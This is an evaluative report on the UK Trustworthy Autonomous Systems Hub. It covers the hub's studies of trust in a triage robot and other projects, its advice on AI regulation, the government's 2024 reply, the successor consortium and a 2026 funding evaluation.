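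A second study asked 11 volunteers, aged 18 to 30, to build LEGO models of care robots. Several imagined a robot that would keep secrets and pass no judgement. When the researchers asked them to reverse their stories, one participant pictured a manager exploiting what staff had told the robot. The group was too small to show how common this worry is.

Triage is a useful case for testing the model because patients are vulnerable and usually have little say in which machine is used. If Cameron and colleagues are right, trust in DAISY should depend partly on trust in the NHS. In late 2024, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues asked 20 people in the UK about medical AI, using DAISY as the example (*Cautious optimism*, 2025). Seventeen identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. Some said they would trust the NHS and British regulators, while others were much more cautious. One person's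 trust in a certified system would depend on who had certified it. Another was happy to share data for research but not for profit. As the model predicts, these answers concern the organisations behind the machine.

Many of the other answers were about the machine. Participants asked whether it would understand their accents or allow for dyslexia, and whether older people could read the screen. Fifteen of the 20 identified equitable access as a significant concern. Confidence in the NHS would not solve these problems. The version of DAISY at Scarborough takes symptoms by touchscreen, in English.

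The model also does not account well for patients who might trust the robot more because they trust the staff less. Some participants saw an advantage in talking to a machine because a human doctor might judge them. Doctors had sometimes not taken one participant's symptoms seriously, and that participant hoped AI could help correct this. The model could treat the doctor and the hospital as separate parties, but it would then need more than three parties.

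Neither the interviews nor the Scarborough study can settle the matter. The interview participants were responding to a description of DAISY, and the researchers did not set out to test the triad. The Scarborough study took place at a single hospital. A direct test would be to give similar patients the same robot and tell some that the NHS runs it and others that a private company does.

### Pupils, swarms and cats

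In another pump-priming project, disabled pupils at Greenacre School worked as co-researchers with University of Sheffield researchers and made their own prototypes, according to the project's website, Reimagining TAS. They too thought it important for trust to know a machine's designers and be able to talk to them. The pupils were also interested in machines that would help with boxing, dancing and make-up, whereas discussions of disability and autonomous systems tend to treat the machines as aids. They suggested that a robot that helps someone to dress might need to slow down and pause.

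The project ended in spring 2023. It produced a literature review, an animation and material used as a case study in two Sheffield modules, each with about 20 students. It did not aim to develop a product. The pupils' main conclusion was that no single design would suit everyone.

In the Kaspar Explains project, Farshid Amirabdollahian and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire studied the use of causal explanations, which tell a child why something happened, when the robot Kaspar interacts with autistic children. According to the hub's showcase programme, the aim was to help the children understand the world. The programme doesn't give the number of participants or any results. Children may also learn just from playing with a robot, so researchers would need to compare sessions with and without explanations to find out whether the explanations help.

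Sabine Hauert of Bristol presented work on swarms, in which many robots act together. Her exhibit covered techniques for deploying several types of robot in logistics, construction and environmental monitoring. Another exhibit aimed to reduce the workload of a person supervising a swarm while improving the performance of the whole team. The programme lists no measurements for either exhibit and no site where such a swarm was in use. It also doesn't distinguish hub funding from the funding of Bristol's functionality node, which also studied swarms.

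At the same showcase, Craig Vear of Nottingham presented Jess+, a musical robot for disabled people, again without results. Inclusion in the exhibition is evidence that researchers could demonstrate the swarms, Jess+ and Kaspar Explains in March 2024, but not that a school, warehouse or orchestra had adopted them. Their status in 2026 is unclear.

Cat Royale was an art installation in which a robot arm played with cats. The artists' group Blast Theory made it with researchers at Nottingham, and it was never meant for regular use. Schneiders describes it as a way to show how people build an autonomous system that still has humans in the loop, and what trade-offs they make. The team also wanted to learn how such machines might affect the welfare of animals and people. The social triad is awkward to apply here because a cat has no opinion of the organisation that deployed the robot. Its owner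 and the audience do, and they have to decide whether the arrangement is good for the cat.

### What to teach engineers

The hub set up its Syllabus Lab to work out what people who build autonomous systems should learn. Naiseh and colleagues relied mainly on existing surveys for employers' views. One survey covered 118 British AI organisations, many of which had created jobs that combine AI with knowledge of a field such as law, and had trouble filling them. In another, employers complained that new graduates lacked practical experience and did not understand how AI might affect society.

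The experts' input came from the 14 people who stayed for the working session of the September 2021 workshop. They split into three groups, on skills, university courses and industry training, and drafted a list of 20 skills. The list includes programming, hardware design, risk assessment, teamwork, critical thinking and an understanding of regulation.

The experts considered all of these necessary for every future engineer of such systems. But they also recommended finding out which skills each role requires, which would be unnecessary if every role required them all. Naiseh and colleagues leave the question to further research. The other recommendations were for courses that cross disciplines, a more diverse workforce, and practical support such as internships and laboratories. Teaching would be hard to organise, since few lecturers can cover engineering, ethics and psychology, and several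 departments would have to cooperate on one course.

The Lab's next step was to turn the results of hub projects into open teaching materials and then study whether those materials taught the right skills. The two Sheffield modules are a small example of project work reaching students, though the project's own researchers brought it into the modules.

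## Policy advice, the close and what followed, 2021 to 2026

The hub began its policy work before most of its projects had results. From 30 June to 2 July 2021 it held a conference on healthcare and security with the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. *Trusting Machines?* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2021) summarises the talks, so the opinions in it are the speakers' own, not advice from the hub.

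On the first day two speakers disagreed about military competition. Frank Hoffman of the National Defense University in Washington expected international law to limit what the United States could build, since China and Russia might not accept the same limits. He saw a contest for talented people rather than an arms race. Kenneth Payne of King's College London thought there was an arms race and that Britain was fairly well placed in it, despite having no technology giants. But he expected British forces to struggle to adapt, because armed forces are hierarchical and reluctant to change what works.

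A panel on the second day was closer to the hub's subject. Karen Brady of the charity Guide Dogs described building trust between a person and a dog that share no language. Her trainers teach people where humans tend to overestimate their abilities, and compare this with what a highly trained dog would do in the same situation. Keith Dear of Fujitsu said that trust between people rests on ability, integrity and benevolence. He didn't think a machine could have integrity, so he wanted people to base their trust in a machine on knowing what it can and cannot do.

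Michael Nix, a clinical scientist at an NHS trust in Leeds, wanted patients and clinicians to have the right amount of confidence in each AI decision. He proposed to achieve this by training staff, testing systems where they will be used, explaining the risks in everyday terms and identifying likely failures. Appropriate confidence is a better target than the wider adoption that ministers wanted in 2020, because a doctor who ignores a bad recommendation then counts as a success.

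### Advice on regulating AI

When the government first asked for evidence on its plans for regulating AI, the governance and functionality nodes submitted a joint response. In *A response to the call for evidence on 'Establishing a pro-innovation approach'*, Onitiu, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) welcomed the plan to keep regulation within each sector. They also thought principles shared across sectors could give companies legal certainty and cover general-purpose tools that nobody regulated at the time. Their main example was medical devices that use AI.

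The government set out its plans more fully in a white paper in March 2023, which proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The hub's reply to the consultation, *AI regulation* (2023), is its most detailed policy advice. Ramchurn and 13 other researchers signed it, including members of the functionality, governance and resilience nodes. Six of them had also written the nodes' earlier response, so the two documents are not independent opinions.

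One question in the white paper was whether organisations should have to make it clear when they use AI. The TAS Hub replied that this was not enough for automated decisions with a direct, material effect on people's lives or livelihoods. The Hub said organisations should also give reasons, including the variables and considerations the algorithm used. Without reasons, people can hardly challenge a decision, and outsiders can't check it for bias, weak evidence or faulty logic.

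The hub's first example was Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent false debt notices to welfare recipients because its algorithm miscalculated their average income. By the hub's figures, the notices totalled $1.2 billion and the settlement cost the government $1.8 billion. Averaging is misleading when earnings vary, because someone who claims benefits for six months and then works for six months appears to have been on half pay all year. If told that the notice relies on an average, that person can use payslips to dispute it.

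The second example was a system in Rotterdam that selected welfare recipients for fraud investigations and was biased against foreign nationals and people who did not speak Dutch. Accenture, which built it, had said it aimed to uphold equality and diversity. The hub concluded that a commitment to principles does not prevent bias, and that companies have to test and audit their systems. The example supports audits more than it supports giving individuals reasons for decisions, because a claimant who learns why the system picked them still can't see how it treats everyone else.

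The hub's own research on different ways of explaining a system complicates the case for explanations, because it had shown that performance can get worse when the people involved differ in expertise. The response gives this result one sentence, with no figures, and cites a 2023 demonstration by Hunt and others of people working with robot swarms. The finding may not apply to someone appealing against a benefits decision, who has time to reread an explanation or get help, while someone supervising a swarm has to use it during the task.

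The TAS Hub took the result to mean that transparency may depend on how much people know about AI. Elsewhere it cited earlier research in which people preferred everyday explanations to technical ones. Together, these points suggest giving the person affected a short, plain reason and giving auditors the full list of variables. The response doesn't propose this. It demands stronger transparency but gives little detail about who each explanation is for.

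The hub objected that people seeking redress mostly have to rely on their individual data protection rights. To use these rights, a person has to discover the harm and then pay for legal help, which is hardest for those with the least money. Workers may not even know that an employer uses software to hire or manage them. The hub therefore wanted continuous monitoring and independent assurance. It also proposed a central reporting service like the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and medical devices.

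The hub did not expect the five principles to settle who is liable when AI causes harm, because liability in England and Wales depends on legal structures. It wanted organisations to agree on responsibility before they adopt a system. For high-risk systems it suggested strict liability (liability without proof of fault), compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, like those for oil pollution. In the collision at sea that Porter and colleagues describe, for example, it may be very difficult to trace a software fault to one company, but a fund could pay the victims' families without tracing it. However, a shared fund can weaken each company's reason to be careful, unless riskier companies pay more.

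The advice on foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks, is less convincing. The TAS Hub wanted developers to show that a model is "safe enough" before release by disclosing its training data and performance and assessing its likely impact. Independent auditors would then check the model against set tests. The proposal is clear, but the hub wanted the Digital Markets Unit, part of the competition regulator, to make and enforce the rules. The hub argued that existing regulators were under-resourced, but the unit would also have needed more money, and it specialised in the market power of large companies.

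The same part of the response treats "weak supervision" as a danger of training on unlabelled data. Weak supervision is a technique for labelling data cheaply, as the title of the cited paper indicates. The response then recommends a product from Snorkel AI, which sells tools for weak supervision, and relies largely on the company's own description of the product.

The response's 14 authors also had an interest in some of their advice. They wanted developers to learn ethical judgement instead of ticking boxes, and suggested that universities teach it, citing the work of one of the 14, Jonathan Ives at Bristol. The suggestion may still be right, and the response acknowledges that nobody, including academics, is wholly outside AI innovation.

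On 22 May 2023 the hub held a workshop for regulators from several industries, who consistently said that they had too few technical experts on AI. The hub asked the government to help regulators recruit and train staff, and to encourage more contact with academic researchers. It doubted that a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision, would work well without such experts.

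### The government's reply

The reply came in February 2024, in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024).

| Subject | What the hub wanted | Government position, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Reasons for decisions that directly affect lives or livelihoods | Central government departments must provide information about the algorithmic tools they use |
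| Redress | Continuous monitoring, independent assurance and a central reporting service | Regulators to clarify existing routes; work on liability to continue |
| Legal duty on regulators to consider the principles | Yes, with flexibility and regular review | Not yet; a decision after a period without one |
| Regulators' expertise | Recruitment, training and more contact with academics | £10 million for skills and tools, and closer links with UKRI research |
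| Foundation models | Safety evidence and independent audits before release | Voluntary measures, with binding rules under consideration |

The hub and the government were closest on regulators' expertise. The government dropped its earlier idea of a central pool of experts after regulators said they needed skills and tools for their own fields. It planned to direct the £10 million particularly to regulators with less experience of AI. UKRI also committed to connecting regulators with the researchers it would fund in future, which was close to what the hub had requested.

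They were furthest apart on automated decisions. The government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central departments and planned to extend it to more of the public sector. Under the standard, public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. A department with a scheme like Robodebt would have to describe it, which might let outsiders notice the averaging. But a person who received a debt notice couldn't learn why from that description, and the standard doesn't cover private employers or banks. The government also pointed to a data protection bill that would clarify people's rights when a fully automated decision affects them significantly, but the bill fell at the 2024 general election.

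The disagreement over the legal duty was mainly about timing. The hub had warned that a duty might make it harder for regulators to adapt, and the government gave adaptability as its reason for waiting. But the hub also expected companies under light-touch regulation to interpret loose principles in whatever way made their own products look best, a problem that waiting left unresolved. It wanted auditors to check those interpretations.

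The government partly agreed with the hub on foundation models. It accepted that existing law was unlikely to cover the developers of the most capable systems well enough to reduce the risks, and it was considering licences and permits before release. It had more reservations about measuring computing power, which the hub had supported as one governance tool. Half of those who answered the question thought computing power a poor basis for deciding which models to regulate. The government called it imperfect but thought it might need such a measure, combined with capability tests, when rules have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

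None of this shows that the hub changed the government's mind. Many of the consultation's 409 written responses made the same points. More than half of those who answered the question on redress thought the existing routes inadequate, and most doubted that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly. Regulators also told the government directly that they needed more expertise. The published list of respondents doesn't include the hub, but it covers only people who used the online survey and agreed to be named. Another 177 responses came by email, and the hub may have sent one of them.

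### The showcase and the successor

The programme held its closing showcase in London on 5 and 6 March 2024, a month after the government's reply. An official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had written the reply, joined a panel on AI regulation with two of the researchers who had signed the hub's response. Other speakers came from the self-driving car companies Wayve and Oxa, the Law Commission, BAE Systems and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

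The event had six themes: the creative industries, defence, energy and the environment, regulation, health, and transport. Finance, manufacturing and connected devices, three of the seven sectors the hub first chose, had no session of their own. Energy and the environment was not one of those seven, and its projects included a route planner for electric cars, a personal carbon budget and a system for finding pests and diseases in forests. The change in sectors may reflect which researchers applied for funding.

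In the UKRI TAS Hub's event programme, Ramchurn called the showcase "a window into the early results". Michael Boniface, the hub's impact director, went further, saying the work had shown how autonomous systems can improve lives and contribute to a productive economy. Ramchurn's description fits the evidence better. DAISY, for example, had not yet been used with a patient. The results were still early even though the hub was well into the last year of its planned funding.

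That funding was due to end in the autumn of 2024, a few months after the responsibility grants. The Edinburgh node ended that October.

The government had already announced £31 million for a successor to the hub on 14 June 2023, more than a year before the hub was due to close. The money was for a new consortium led by the University of Southampton, which became Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), again under Ramchurn. According to the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, the consortium was to create a British and international "ecosystem" for responsible and trustworthy AI. The £31 million was more than two and a half times the hub's £11.7 million and almost as much as the whole earlier programme had received.

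Southampton also led the new consortium, which kept much of the hub's approach. It would fund research across disciplines and work with business and the public sector, but it covered AI in general and not only autonomous systems. The UK government did not mention the six nodes in its announcement, and the new award did not extend their separate grants.

Having a successor was an advantage. Leaders of the government's clean air research programme, which had the same funder, feared that its networks and its links with policymakers would break up without one. The long overlap gave Southampton time to keep its staff and partners together. It will also make later achievements hard to assign to one grant or the other, especially where the same people worked on both.

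### The 2026 evaluation

Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation*, published in April 2026, covers all 34 programmes that the fund paid for. It makes one specific claim about this programme's influence on policy, that the Department for Transport used information from the programme in developing its 2025 Transport AI Action Plan. The plan sets out how the department is working with AI.

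This is one of six examples of influence on policy, which Technopolis attributes to government representatives. The department had been a partner in the programme from the beginning, so its officials were well placed to know what they had used, but they also had some reason to speak well of a joint project. The claim is vaguer than some of the others. Technopolis reports that the government changed its guidance on identifying and supporting victims of modern slavery in line with the researchers' recommendations, but for the transport plan it doesn't name the finding, the project or the part of the plan concerned. It also credits the programme as a whole, so the information could have come from the hub, a node or a responsibility project.

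Technopolis closely followed eight programmes as case studies, and its evaluation describes how their researchers worked with officials and what came of it. These programmes dealt with the security of connected devices, space weather, plant diseases, adolescent mental health, productivity, modern slavery, clean air and the national time signal. The evaluation has no such account of the trustworthy autonomous systems programme, which was not one of the case studies.

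The evaluation's figures are mostly favourable, but they describe the whole fund:

| Measure | Strategic Priorities Fund | Other UKRI grants |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in academic papers, adjusted for field | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| Citations in policy documents (UK average = 1) | 1.71 | 1.20 |
| Reported influences on policy per £1 million, grants starting 2019–2022 | 1.78 | 0.64 |

This £33.9 million programme accounts for about 4 per cent of the fund, so it could have done much better or much worse than these averages without noticeably changing them. The last row also relies on researchers' own reports of their influence.

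Technopolis scored research teams on how varied their members' academic backgrounds were, based on the subjects in which they had previously published, with 1 as the world average. The programme's York responsibility project scored 3.3, the seventh-highest among the 260 projects with enough data. The programme had wanted mixed teams, and this project had one. The score doesn't measure the quality of the research, and it is adjusted for subject, so a project can score highly partly because mixed teams are rare in its field.

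Technopolis judges that the fund as a whole was good value for money, mainly by comparing its research outputs with those of other UKRI grants. Only four programmes had put a monetary value on their benefits. No programme's impact evaluation had found evidence of social outcomes attributable to the programme. It may have been too early for such evidence, since Technopolis expects social outcomes two to three years after a programme ends. It conducted its interviews and surveys between March and July 2025, less than a year after the hub's funding was due to end.
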